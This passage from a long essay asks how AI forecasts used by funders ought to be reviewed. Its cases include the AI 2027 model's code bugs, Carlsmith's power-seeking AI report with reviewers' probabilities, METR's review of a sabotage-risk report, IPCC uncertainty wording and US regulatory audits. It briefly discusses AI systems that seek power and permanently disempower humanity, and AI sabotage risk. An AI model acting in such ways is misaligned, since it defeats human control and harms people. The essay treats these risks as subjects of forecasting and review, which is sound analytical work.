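Making the starting AI 60 billion times less capable adds more than 13 years to the first forecast and eight months to the second. The full model, which also allowed for slower growth, was less extreme. A Reddit user reran it with a starting value of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035.

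The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts the algebra but rejects the test. It argues that the rate at which task length doubles depends on AI's current capability, so anyone who lowers the starting length should also slow the first doubling. This is a fair answer. Under that rule, the same formula puts a 15-nanosecond AI about 159 years behind a 15-minute one, so the starting point matters a great deal. But the published code let users change one number without the other, and the original write-up contained no warning against this.

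Past data weren't enough to determine which curve to use. Two formulas that titotal fitted to the same measurements matched them about equally well, but one gave an infinite task length by 2030 and the other gave a task length of a few months.

### What the authors conceded

The most consequential bug became apparent when titotal ran the model backward. In the model, research in 2022 was slower with AI than it would have been without it, which is impossible if "without AI" is the baseline.

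In the model, AI makes research 1.1 times as fast as normal at the start and, by Lifland's estimate, 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder arrives. Lifland had meant to interpolate between the gains over normal speed, 0.1 and 7.5. Their geometric mean is 0.87, so halfway to the superhuman coder, research should have been 1.87 times as fast as normal. The code instead took the geometric mean of the total speeds, 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06, so it greatly overestimated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived.

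Fixing this bug alone delayed the median forecast for a superhuman coder by nine months. The authors also made changes prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of their own. Together with the bug fix, these changes moved the median in the simpler version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The authors call the shift substantial but normal for a young field, though it might matter more than that to a funder deciding whether a two-year fellowship will finish in time.

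They concede that they never ran the model backward before release and that doing so would have revealed the bug. They could have run that test without a panel of experts.

titotal also noticed that a widely shared graph of task length didn't come from the model. Its caption gave a 15% reduction in each doubling, while the model used 10%. The authors agreed that they should have plotted a real run or labelled the graph more clearly. Months later they found a further bug in it themselves. The code had sped up each doubling of the logarithm of task length instead of each doubling of the length, which made the curve climb too fast in 2025. They argue that the mistake understated their case, since new AI systems would have looked further ahead of a correct curve. That may be true, but people who compared new results with the graph were still testing something other than the forecast.

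The authors still defend superexponential growth, and now think it deserved a probability above 45%. If people eventually build an AI that beats human experts at tasks of every length, its task length will be infinite, which steady doubling can never reach. They also expect long projects to depend on the same few skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that can handle a thousand-year project should need little more to handle a two-thousand-year one. titotal doubts this for current systems, which learn from examples, because far fewer examples exist of year-long projects than of short ones.

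The first argument is good evidence that growth must outpace steady doubling at some point if such an AI is ever built. It doesn't show that the speed-up has begun or that it is 10% per doubling. Lifland, an author of the published curve, tried estimating the difficulty of longer tasks without looking at what the answers implied for the model. The estimates implied that each doubling would get about 7% easier between hours and weeks but 30% easier between weeks and years. By these estimates, the published curve was too fast early on and too slow later. The project kept this type of curve in the model it released at the end of December 2025, and only in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) did it add a method that depends much less on the assumption.

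Public criticism worked well here, but it depended heavily on one person, a computational physicist called titotal. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another reader describes examining the code earlier, distrusting the superexponential curve and setting its probability to roughly zero, but still missing how strangely the curve behaved and many of the other problems. titotal's critique was almost as long as the original write-up, and the work was unpaid until the authors awarded a bounty. The critique contained a mistake about what the write-up had disclosed, which titotal corrected after the authors pointed it out. By then almost a million people had visited the *AI 2027* website.

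### Reviewers who disagreed about everything

Some forecasts have no bug to find. Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, released a report in 2021 on whether AI systems might seek power in ways their makers didn't intend and end up permanently disempowering humanity. Carlsmith broke the argument into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
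|---|---|
| People can build AI capable enough to plan strategically and act on its plans | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has lost power for good | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

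The product is about 5%. Open Philanthropy then asked outside experts for written reviews and published them, which few funders do with criticism of their own staff. Six of the reviewers gave these overall probabilities:

| Reviewer | Probability of catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Nate Soares, AI safety researcher | Above 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, later the leader of *AI 2027* | 65% |
| Neel Nanda, AI safety researcher | 9% |
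| Christian Tarsney, philosopher | 3.5% |
| David Wallace, philosopher of physics | 2% |
| David Thorstad, philosopher | 0.00002% |

The highest estimate is almost four million times the lowest. Conventional peer review would have ended with a decision to publish or reject, and readers would not have seen this spread.

Reviewers also disagreed with Carlsmith on points that more careful arithmetic can't resolve. Soares objected to the six-step structure because a person who is a little too cautious at every step will end up with a product that is much too low. Doubling only the two 40% steps raises Carlsmith's estimate from 5% to 21%. Thorstad thought the report offered too little argument that AI systems would seek power.

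Carlsmith's own estimate had risen above 10% by 2022. The short note announcing this did not break the change down by step, so readers can't tell whether any reviewer caused the increase. The reviews can still help a funder decide whether to pay for something like the $200 million safeguard in the earlier example. Five of the six estimates are above that safeguard's break-even probability of 0.2%, so the funder only has to judge whether Thorstad's estimate, the one exception, is right.

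### Evidence that outsiders can't see

The public can't rerun the tests behind AI companies' reports on the risks of their own models. In 2025, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR agreed with the conclusion but published its disagreements with parts of the reasoning. The same year, OpenAI took advice from outside experts on how it tested the dangers of a model it planned to release for anyone to download, and listed the recommendations it had followed and those it had rejected.

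These reviewers could check things that a critic like titotal could not. But the companies invited them and decided what they would see, and we have no independent record of what they missed. Confidential review is still worth having here, since the alternative is to take the company's word. The InterAcademy Council's point about review editors applies even more strongly in this case, so someone other than the company should choose the reviewers.

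### Matching the check to the error

Careful readers can catch contradictions, missing sources and neglected evidence in a draft, and the glacier reviewers caught all three. They needed an independent editor who could hold the paragraph back until the authors changed it. Publishing the reviewers' comments afterward helps explain a failure, but it came too late to prevent this one.

Other errors are found only when somebody redoes the work, by tracing a citation to its source or running a model with absurd inputs. Reviewers rarely do this, before or after publication, unless it is their specific task. A funder could offer titotal's $500 bounty a month before release instead of afterward, and ask two or three people to try to break the code. This would cost very little for a model of about 300 lines, and would probably have caught the nine-month bug before the website launched.

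Catching error ranges that are too narrow requires something closer to the Lewis committee, with months to spend and authority over the whole calculation. Few AI forecasts justify that expense, but one that guides hundreds of millions of dollars in spending might. Where experts disagree, as they did about Carlsmith's report, reviewers help most by writing down their own probabilities separately and showing the funder all of them.

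## Are formal rules followed, and how long do they take?

A well-designed review doesn't help a funder if authors skip it or if it finishes after the funder has committed the money. US agencies and the IPCC have had written rules on uncertainty for more than twenty years, and auditors and researchers have checked how closely people follow them. Authors usually supply the most visible parts, such as a cost estimate or a confidence rating, but handle the uncertainty behind them much less consistently. The full IPCC procedure also takes several times longer than the time the AI Futures Project now expects to pass before AI outperforms human researchers.

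### Audits of US regulatory analyses

One of the most detailed audits comes from the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University that generally favors lighter regulation. *Evaluating the Quality and Use of Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Ellig, 2016) covers 130 regulations that executive agencies proposed between 2008 and 2013. All had large economic effects, required or banned something, and had passed review by OIRA, the White House office that checks draft rules. Two trained evaluators scored each regulation's impact analysis from 0 to 5 on its treatment of the problem, the alternatives, the benefits and the costs. The average score was 10.7 out of 20, and the highest was 18.

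The evaluators also scored how each analysis dealt with uncertainty:

| Uncertainty about | Reasonably thorough | In between | Little or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the problem exists, and its size | 7 | 54 | 69 |
| Benefits | 37 | 58 | 35 |
| Costs | 38 | 51 | 41 |

Agencies did worst on the most basic question, which is how large the danger is. That question is also the hardest one for AI safety funders, because experts disagree about it far more than about what a grant will cost.

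These scores measure completeness, so an analysis can score well and still be wrong. In one of Ellig's examples, the Department of Agriculture wanted to inspect catfish processing plants. Its risk assessment had found only one salmonella outbreak in 20 years that might have come from catfish. But its cost-benefit study assumed that salmonella was as common in catfish as in chicken, so it predicted that inspections would prevent more illnesses than anyone had ever linked to catfish.

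Checklist audits tend to give better results for this reason. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed 203 rules in *Federal Rulemaking* (2014) and concluded that agencies had included the key elements of cost-benefit analysis, though how often they did so varied with the type of rule. An agency without figures could satisfy the test by discussing costs and benefits in words. In an audit of seven major rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), GAO found that the agency generally used its analyses in decisions but followed OMB's guidance unevenly.

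Ellig found less evidence that analyses had influenced decisions. For 77 of the 130 regulations, agencies reportedly didn't explain how any part of the analysis had affected their choices. That count may be too high. Ellig writes that it covers scores of 0 and 1 but labels it 0 to 2 in the chart, and a 2 stands for "some relevant discussion". Agencies also have a reason not to disclose that an analysis influenced them, because opponents can challenge it in court once an agency relies on it. A private foundation has less to fear from explaining how a forecast affected a grant.

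Agencies almost never planned to check their predictions afterward, and only one analysis had a reasonably complete framework for doing so. AI forecasters who publish dated questions and score the answers already do better.

A newer official count suggests that little has changed. OMB's *Report to Congress on the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulations* (2025) covers major rules from the year ending September 2023. Agencies put a money value on benefits or costs for 30 executive-branch rules, and on both for 19 of them (63%). In Ellig's sample, 82 of 130 analyses had both, which is also 63%. The two counts aren't strictly comparable because Ellig included analyses with no money values at all, so the newer figure looks somewhat better than it should. The check on compliance was also slow, as OMB published its count about 15 months after the year ended.

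Spending programs seem to get less careful analysis than regulations. The Mercatus team also scored 40 rules that carry out federal spending or revenue programs, but stopped because most of the analyses were "quite inferior" to those for the other rules. Spending also gets less outside attention. Robinson (2025) notes in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that OMB received 4,492 comments on its 2023 draft of Circular A-4, which covers regulations, and only 50 on the companion circular for federal investments. Robinson suggests this is probably because companies fight rules that cost them money, while the costs of public spending are harder to see. AI safety grants have the same problem. A grant based on a poor forecast imposes no compliance costs, so few outsiders have a reason to examine the forecast.

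### Time, staff and training

Robinson, a Harvard researcher with more than 40 years' experience in policy analysis, says agencies often ignore several of A-4's requirements. They may lack data, time or knowledge, disagree with the rules, or worry about undermining a policy the administration prefers. OMB may also enforce the rules too weakly. Robinson considers it unclear how much each reason contributes. This matters for anyone copying the rules, because extra staff would help a forecaster who is short of time, but not one who fears that an honest range of dates would weaken the case for a favorite project.

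Robinson mostly emphasizes practical obstacles. Analysts often work to tight deadlines with few colleagues and poor data, and universities rarely teach cost-benefit analysis in any depth. Analysts will ignore guidance that is impossible to carry out, that they don't understand, or that conflicts with the law or with policy goals. This is an experienced practitioner's judgment rather than a measured result, but it is consistent with the audits, in which agencies did best on the easier tasks.

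*Addressing Uncertainty in Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Baxter, Raich and Dillon-Merrill, 2021), a white paper for the US health department, is one attempt to fill the gap. It explains when to use each method and works through examples from real regulations. It also describes how an analyst can follow the rules and still mislead. If the analyst knows the small uncertainties well but not the large ones, simulating only the small ones produces a narrow range that leaves out the main source of doubt. The AI equivalent would be to run 10,000 simulations of computing costs without asking whether more computing power will keep improving AI.

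One rule can also make another harder to follow. Federal employees and contractors need OMB's clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act to run a survey, and Robinson calls this a major barrier to the research that regulatory analyses need. A federal agency that wanted to survey AI researchers about their timelines would probably face the same barrier.

### How IPCC authors use their own vocabulary

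*Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of experts working on the IPCC's sixth assessment cycle. Among physical scientists, 81% said they always or very frequently followed the guidance on confidence, compared with 69% of earth scientists and between 50% and 53% of life scientists, social scientists and engineers. Only 16 physical scientists answered, so the 81% represents 13 people.

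Some of the others thought the scales didn't suit their subjects. One expert asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" The scales would be hard to apply to an AI assessment for the same reason, because it combines measured trends in computing with arguments about how companies and governments will behave.

Many experts would also give confidence ratings where the guidance tells them not to. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors are supposed to report those two labels without a confidence rating, but only 12% of the experts said they would do so. They were judging abstract combinations of evidence and agreement, so they might be more careful with a real finding. But estimates of extinction from AI have limited evidence and low agreement, and an AI assessment that adopted the rule couldn't assume its authors would follow it.

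Kause and colleagues then asked the experts what range of probabilities a phrase conveyed. When "likely" came with "high confidence", 50% of the experts' ranges fell inside the official 66–100%, compared with 18% when it came with "medium confidence". For "very unlikely" (0–10%), the figures were 42% and 20%. The test is strict, since a range of 65–90% for "likely" counts as a failure. Still, the lower confidence rating shifted the experts' ranges toward 50%, although the IPCC intends likelihood and confidence to measure different things.

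*Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment* describes confusion between the likelihood and confidence scales as a persistent problem for authors and readers. IPCC authors interviewed about the 2019 special reports on land and on the oceans and ice disagreed about how the two scales differ. Most said that likelihood terms describe what a model or study found, and that confidence is the authors' judgment of whether to believe it. One treated "very likely" and "very confident" as roughly equivalent.

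The difference between the two views could change a budget. Suppose that 92% of a timeline model's runs produce human-level AI by 2035. An author who takes the first view could write "very likely" and add "medium confidence". If that author gives the model a 50% chance of being sound, and would put the probability at 30% if it isn't, the overall probability is 0.5 × 92% + 0.5 × 30%, or 61%. A funder who takes the second view would plan for a probability of at least 90%.

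The IPCC's summaries for policymakers had about 11 uncertainty terms per page in the 2019 reports, up from an average of 4.3 in the 2007 assessment. But authors use these terms selectively. Low-certainty findings are fairly common in the chapters but almost absent from the summaries. Authors said that space is short and that governments want to hear what scientists know. A summary of AI risks written this way would leave out many of the possibilities that safety funders most need to consider.

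Authors also sometimes use the scale's words in their everyday sense. The land report says that large changes in land use and crops "will likely be necessary", with no apparent probability attached to "likely". Bengio's team might therefore still have used the word loosely even if it had adopted a scale.

The interviewees mostly blamed a lack of time. Some authors had added the uncertainty terms at the end of writing. Interviewees asked for more practice on examples from their own chapters, and one wanted someone outside the chapter team to check the wording.

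### How long does a formal assessment take?

The biodiversity counterpart of the IPCC, known as IPBES, also has governments review drafts and approve summaries. Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, gives the length of both bodies' cycles and compares them with the UN AI panel's. The AI Futures Project's four forecasts between December 2025 and November 2026 came about three and a half months apart on average. At that pace, it would revise its forecast this many times during each cycle:

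| Body | Length of cycle | Forecast revisions in that time |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | 6–7 years | 21–24 |
| IPBES | 3 years | About 10 |
| UN AI panel | 1 year | 3 or 4 |

The project moved its dates by more than a year at least twice in those eleven months, so an annual report can miss a large change. A funder could ignore many small revisions.

A report's evidence ages during review and again while readers wait for the next report. If the evidence is r months old at publication and the next report appears c months later, its average age while the report is current is r + c/2 months. The UN panel's preliminary report used figures about a month old. With a year between reports, the average age is 1 + 6, or seven months, and an extra month of outside review would raise it to eight. Publishing every six months would more than offset the extra review, lowering the average to 2 + 3, or five months,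 but the panel's members would have to write twice as often.

The panel can already publish thematic briefs between its annual reports. Oweke says these briefs get less scientific scrutiny, so the newest evidence will get the weakest check. Governments set the rules for the IPCC and IPBES, but they couldn't agree on detailed rules for the AI panel, so its forty experts, who mostly meet online, have to write their own.

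IPCC authors are volunteers, so an assessment's budget understates the work involved. Many spend hundreds of hours on a report, mostly in the evenings and at weekends, and part of that time goes to answering comments. The IPCC chapter with the glacier error received 1,553 comments. At ten minutes each, answering them would take about 260 hours. The AI Futures Project's November post received 62, which would take about ten hours at the same rate. Most AI forecasters could therefore find time to answer every comment.

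A large public consultation is less efficient. Of the 4,492 comments on the draft of Circular A-4, only 185 were unique and substantive, by a count Robinson cites. OMB took seven months to finalize the draft, and its long published reply still didn't cover every comment.

### Faster designs

A funder can save the most by reserving careful review for forecasts that guide a lot of money. US agencies already do this, with the strictest requirements for rules above A-4's $1 billion threshold. For rules below that threshold, Baxter and colleagues say the choice of method depends partly on whether the uncertainty could turn a net benefit into a loss or change which option ranks first. If it couldn't, a simple method is enough. They suggest checking this with a quick screening analysis that uses rough assumptions and available data.

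One reason for this approach is that a $20,000 review adds 0.2% to the cost of a $10 million grant but 20% to the cost of a $100,000 one. There is less evidence that thresholds make people do good work. Every regulation in the Mercatus audit was important enough to require a full analysis, but about three in ten analyses included little or no discussion of uncertainty in costs.

The delay caused by a review can cost more than the reviewers' fee. In the invented forecast near the beginning, AI has an 18% chance of arriving in 2028, or about 1.5% a month. Suppose a project is worth the $10 million it costs if it finishes before AI arrives, and nothing otherwise. Delaying its completion by a month that year would lose about $150,000 in expected value, more than seven times the reviewers' fee. Limiting the review to three weeks would reduce the loss to roughly $100,000. The funder could avoid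 much of the remaining loss by paying a first installment during the review.

However, experience with short deadlines is not encouraging. The IPCC prepares its special reports faster than its main assessments, and interviewees blamed the time pressure for careless wording about uncertainty. The UN panel also rushed its preliminary report. Both deadlines covered whole reports. A three-week limit on one narrow task, such as trying to break a model's code, might work better, but none of these examples included one.

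Another option is to have the same people review many forecasts. Graham and Noe argue that OIRA builds expertise this way, and since February 2025 it has also reviewed rules from independent agencies. But OIRA had cleared all 130 regulations in the Mercatus audit, including the 69 that barely discussed uncertainty about the problem. The analyses might have been worse without OIRA, but the audit included no comparable rules that OIRA hadn't reviewed, so it can't be used to test this.

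In 2017, after GAO's audit, the EPA reported that its in-house economists would review major analyses in writing before they went to OMB. GAO marked its recommendation as implemented, which shows that the EPA adopted this step but not that the analyses improved. Several AI funders could similarly share a small standing group of reviewers. They would need to rotate the members, since reviewers who see the same forecasters every few months may become too comfortable with the forecasters' assumptions.

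Reviewers could also check a forecast thoroughly once and then review only the changes. Robinson proposed a related idea for regulation, a central library of finished analyses that later analysts could build on, but OMB didn't include it in its revision of A-4.

The AI Futures Project's three updates give some idea of how well this would work for AI. Only the April 2026 update would have qualified for a quick check. It mainly changed input values, which a reviewer could have checked in days. The problems the forecasters reported in August and November would both have required a new review of the model's structure, though reviewers would still have saved time on the parts that stayed the same.

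## Do formal standards earn trust, or give opponents a tool?

Supporters of formal rules expect them to make forecasts more credible to the people who set budgets, which could make the rules worth having even if authors follow them only in part. Critics worry that anyone who dislikes a forecast could use the rules to delay, soften or reject it. In the best experiments so far, experts who admitted uncertainty lost little trust and gained none. Several governments have used rules on uncertainty for political ends.

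### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first, some participants read that an official report put the number of unemployed people in Britain at 1,484,000. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read instead that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. Across all four experiments, the two additions changed trust by these amounts, in standard deviations:

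| Added to the estimate | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A sentence saying the figure is uncertain | −0.55 | −0.21 |

If we pick at random one person who saw the range and one who saw only the estimate, the person who saw only the estimate will trust the number more about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the range had no effect. If the first person saw the vague sentence instead of the range, this rises to about 65%.

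One of the experiments used migration figures, which are more contested. People who disliked immigration trusted the official number less to begin with, but stating the uncertainty affected them no differently from anyone else. The researchers also tested 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article. Adding the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% didn't measurably change trust in the number or in the statisticians.

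These were all estimates of the present or the past. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) also tested a forecast in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. In May 2020 they told some of their 2,309 British participants to expect about 591 COVID-19 deaths a day in the coming week. Adding a range of 371 to 1,081 had no significant effect on trust in the number or its source. In a larger study of current statistics, with 10,519 people in 12 countries, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. The range did not raise trust in either study, though Kerr and colleagues cite other research that found a gain for earthquake and climate projections.

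An AI forecaster therefore risks little by publishing a range, and more by giving a general warning that the estimate is "highly uncertain". However, the evidence applies only partly to extinction estimates. The top of the COVID range was about three times the bottom, whereas the middle half of AI experts' extinction estimates in the 2022 tournament spans a factor of 48. The participants in the COVID study were also members of the public with no money to allocate.

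Neither team tested whether outside review makes people trust a number more, which is much of what supporters of formal rules promise. In the experiment with the imaginary financial adviser, people mostly judged the adviser by how the implied advice turned out. If that result applies to forecasters, even a well-reviewed one may get little credit for the review.

### Trust after the climate scandals

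Climate science had official backing and years of formal review when two scandals broke. In November 2009 somebody released private emails between climate scientists, which newspapers called Climategate. Two months later the IPCC had to investigate a false date it had given for the loss of Himalayan glaciers.

Two American research groups disagreed about whether the Climategate emails damaged trust in scientists. *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) compared national surveys from before and after the emails and found significant declines in trust in scientists and in belief in climate change. According to their working paper, trust fell mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views, and Americans still trusted scientists more than any other source on global warming. But in Jon Krosnick's surveys, 68% of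 Americans trusted scientists in 2008 and 70% in 2009, according to a Stanford Woods Institute article. Krosnick concluded that the emails had no meaningful effect.

Both could be right. Krosnick counted everyone who trusted scientists "completely, a lot or a moderate amount", so a person who went from complete to moderate trust wouldn't change the total. A sharp fall within one political group could also disappear in a national average.

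Both surveys measured how people reacted to scientists' private conduct, not how a failure of review affects trust. The Leiserowitz team finished its second survey on 3 January 2010, and the IPCC didn't announce its glacier investigation until 18 January. The surveys also came too early to show whether the InterAcademy Council's inquiry repaired any damage.

### How governments bargain over the IPCC's words

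When government delegates approve an IPCC summary line by line, the official vocabulary for uncertainty gives them grounds to object. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, describes how delegates used that vocabulary to object at the online meeting in July and August 2021 that approved the physical science summary.

Saudi Arabia objected to calling human influence on the climate unequivocal, and India said that confidence varied between the atmosphere, the ocean and the land. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who co-chaired the session, replied that calling the influence unequivocal was a statement of fact. Delegates settled on naming the three separately instead of referring to the "climate system".

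For another paragraph, Saudi Arabia preferred "main" to "dominant" because "dominant" wasn't a calibrated term. It also argued that "more than 50%" meant "likely". On the IPCC's scale, a probability above 50% is "more likely than not", and "likely" starts at 66%, so a delegate could cite the scale while misreading it.

Germany, by contrast, asked why the summary called it "virtually certain", rather than a fact, that land will keep warming more than the ocean. The authors answered that natural variability could hide the difference for a while.

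The findings changed little in these exchanges, so the main visible harm was lost time. But authors know beforehand which statements will cause a fight, and some told an interviewer that they consider leaving those out of the summary. The statements stay in the long report, where fewer officials will read them, and nobody outside the author teams can count the omissions.

Delegates can bargain this way only because their approval is required. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel don't need government approval for their text, so either could adopt a likelihood scale without leading to line-by-line negotiation.

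### The Gold Standard Science order

Politicians can also misuse rules by enforcing them. *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an executive order President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, includes much of what supporters of formal rules want. Federal employees must document uncertainties, show how they carry through their models and say how likely their scenarios are. Agencies must publish the data and code behind influential findings, subject their science to "unbiased peer review" and allow dissent.

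The order gives some good reasons for this. The National Marine Fisheries Service had used a worst-case projection for right whales, which it believed was "very likely" wrong, to justify a plan that could have destroyed Maine's lobster fishery. A federal appeals court overturned the agency's opinion. An agency that presented the worst AI scenario as its forecast would deserve the same criticism.

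Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, defended the order as a restatement of established good practice. *Ruse or Reform?* (Taylor 2025) quotes him accusing critics of caring more about "their preferred policy outcomes" than about scientific rigor. The principles themselves were not very controversial. In *Leading in Gold Standard Science* (2025), the National Institutes of Health presented them as its existing practice and said it welcomed the chance to reaffirm them.

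The dispute is mostly about who applies the rules. Each agency head picks a senior appointee, usually a political one, to judge alleged violations. This official may correct the agency's science and refer employees for discipline. The official may consult scientists when setting up the process but doesn't have to. David Michaels and Wendy Wagner, two professors who criticized the order in *Science*, said this lets political appointees override government scientists. Kratsios didn't answer that point directly, but argued that people appointed to represent the public should help direct publicly funded research.

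Under the order, agencies should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios only where the law requires it or where the scenarios are "otherwise pertinent". The order sets no threshold for "highly unlikely", so one official could discard the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of the chance of extinction from AI while another kept it as pertinent.

Gehrke and Pacenza (2026), in *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising “Gold Standard” Suppression*, collected examples of selective use. They work for a group that tracks changes to federal websites, and they published on the blog of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which was suing the administration, so they are not neutral observers. Their examples vary in strength:

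- The government closed its main climate website, climate.gov, and told visitors that this was to comply with the order. It didn't explain which principle the site had broken. The administration might well have closed it anyway.
- The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention added a statement to its page on vaccines and autism that studies "have not ruled out the possibility" of a link.
- The EPA cited the peer-review record of an existing assessment of formaldehyde as a reason to recalculate the risk, then said that its own new calculation didn't need peer review.

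The formaldehyde case is the clearest example, because the agency applied a standard to a result it wanted to change and exempted the replacement. The vaccine page shows a weakness in any rule that only asks authors to acknowledge uncertainty. Its wording, like the AI companies' "could not rule out", gives no probability, and such vague statements did the most damage to trust in the experiments. A rule that required a probability or a range would have made the tactic harder to use.

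Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, agreed that the administration might misuse the order but said that scientists had made themselves vulnerable by responding slowly and defensively to criticism. Opponents will find it harder to present an AI forecast as a cover-up if the forecasters have already published the objections and answered them.

### The Energy Department's climate group

In spring 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright assembled five researchers known for doubting mainstream climate science. His department kept the group secret until July, when it released their report. On the same day, the EPA proposed to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for many US climate rules. The proposal cited the report 22 times.

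The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 is meant to prevent this. It requires agencies to disclose their advisory committees, open the meetings and records to the public, and balance the membership. The Environmental Defense Fund (2025) and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued in August, arguing that the department had done none of these things. In emails the groups later obtained, a political appointee told the five that their "exact charge" was to update the science relevant to the EPA's finding (Environmental Defense Fund, *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law*, 2026).

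On 30 January 2026, Judge William Young declared that the law covered the group. Young noted that the department hadn't denied the specific violations, including the lack of open meetings and fair balance (Maize, 2026, *DOE’s climate warming FACA fiasco*). The department responded that the plaintiffs were trying to silence scientists who said climate science was "far from settled".

The court didn't bar the government from using the report to justify federal action, although The Wildlife Society (2026) wrote that the government could no longer do so. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* records that Young had refused an injunction in September and granted only a declaration. The Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* adds that the court considered the harm remedied once the government had released the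 records, and that it dismissed the EPA from the case.

Thirteen days after the judgment, the EPA repealed the finding anyway. Guillén and Chemnick (2026), in *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback*, report that the final rule no longer relied on the group's work "in light of concerns raised by some commenters". The EPA based the repeal on its reading of the law instead. Critics had filed many objections in the public record, and the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine had published a 135-page assessment that found the evidence of harm stronger than in 2009. Formal standards and public criticism together led the EPA to drop a one-sided report from its justification, but they didn't change the decision.

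The required cost-benefit study had a similar effect. Trump announced that the repeal would save more than $1.3 trillion. The EPA's own table showed costs of almost $1.5 trillion, before counting any damage to health or the climate. Under other assumptions, the same study showed a net saving of $250 billion or almost $800 billion. Officials could still choose which number to announce, but reporters could see the others.

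### Would a summary table have helped *AI 2027*?

AI forecasters have had more trouble with newspapers than with governments. On 27 January 2026, the AI Futures Project published a clarification of how its forecasts had changed, after a run of articles about its new model. The AI Futures Project named the outlets and sorted their mistakes into three kinds:

| Mistake | Where it appeared | Would a required summary table have helped? |
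|---|---|---|
| Implying that the authors had been confident of a 2027 date | The Guardian, Inc, Daily Mirror | A little. The scenario had already stressed the uncertainty several times |
| Comparing the old most likely year with new medians | The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post, Daily Mirror | Probably. The authors hadn't put the matching figures side by side |
| Treating the website's default forecast as Kokotajlo's own | The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post, Daily Mirror | Partly. A note on the site said the default used Lifland's inputs |

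The second mistake made the delay in Kokotajlo's median look like three and a half years, when it was about two and a half. The original website gave the old median in a footnote, which a reporter could easily miss.

The reporters misread dates, not probability words, so a likelihood scale wouldn't have prevented any of this. A table of each author's mode, median and range, with the previous forecast beside the new one, would have been more useful. Forecasters could also give reporters a short phrase to copy. For the invented forecast near the beginning, it might be "around 2030, with an 80% chance of falling between the end of 2027 and the end of 2036". The BBC experiment suggests that a newspaper could print the range without losing readers' trust.

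But no table could have influenced press coverage as much as the scenario's title. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) said that *AI 2027* had "predicted" humanity's destruction, and the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". A team that wants people to read its work as one scenario among many should probably leave the year out of the title.

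Standards also don't apply to people who give probabilities in interviews. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists a 99.99% chance of doom from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk and 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, without dates or a common definition of doom. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such numbers is "just making a wild guess". A carefully reviewed estimate would appear alongside these numbers in the same list.

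### Who would choose the reviewers?

Many people qualified to review AI forecasts work for AI companies, own shares in them or depend on grants from a few safety funders. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave a small and less experienced group, but allowing them gives a lot of power to whoever picks the reviewers.

The choice of reviewers can greatly change a panel's median estimate. Of the six reviewers of Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, one put the chance of catastrophe above 77%, and the others put it at 65%, 9%, 3.5%, 2% and 0.00002%. Someone who wanted a particular result could pick three reviewers whose median was as high as 65% or as low as 2%. Drawing names at random would stop the manipulation, but the result would still depend on who was drawn. Of the 20 possible panels of three, ten have a median of 9% or more and ten have a median of 3.5% or less. A program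 that breaks even at a 5% chance of catastrophe would therefore have an even chance of passing. It's safer to collect and publish every estimate.

Courts deal with the same problem by not letting litigants pick the judge and by having judges withdraw when someone could reasonably question their impartiality. The first judge assigned to the climate-group case withdrew two days after the plaintiffs filed it, and the court reassigned it to Young. AI safety has far fewer qualified people, so withdrawals could soon leave no one available.

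Declarations of interest help outside critics more than they restrain decision-makers. When the EPA proposed weaker limits on ethylene oxide, a toxic gas, Gehrke and Pacenza could point out that the chemical industry had paid for the newer, more reassuring studies, but the EPA went ahead with its proposal. Reviewers' opinions are worth declaring too. The five members of the climate group held the same opinions, which a list of their funders might not have revealed. AI reviewers should therefore publish their previous risk estimates along with their grants, employers and shares.

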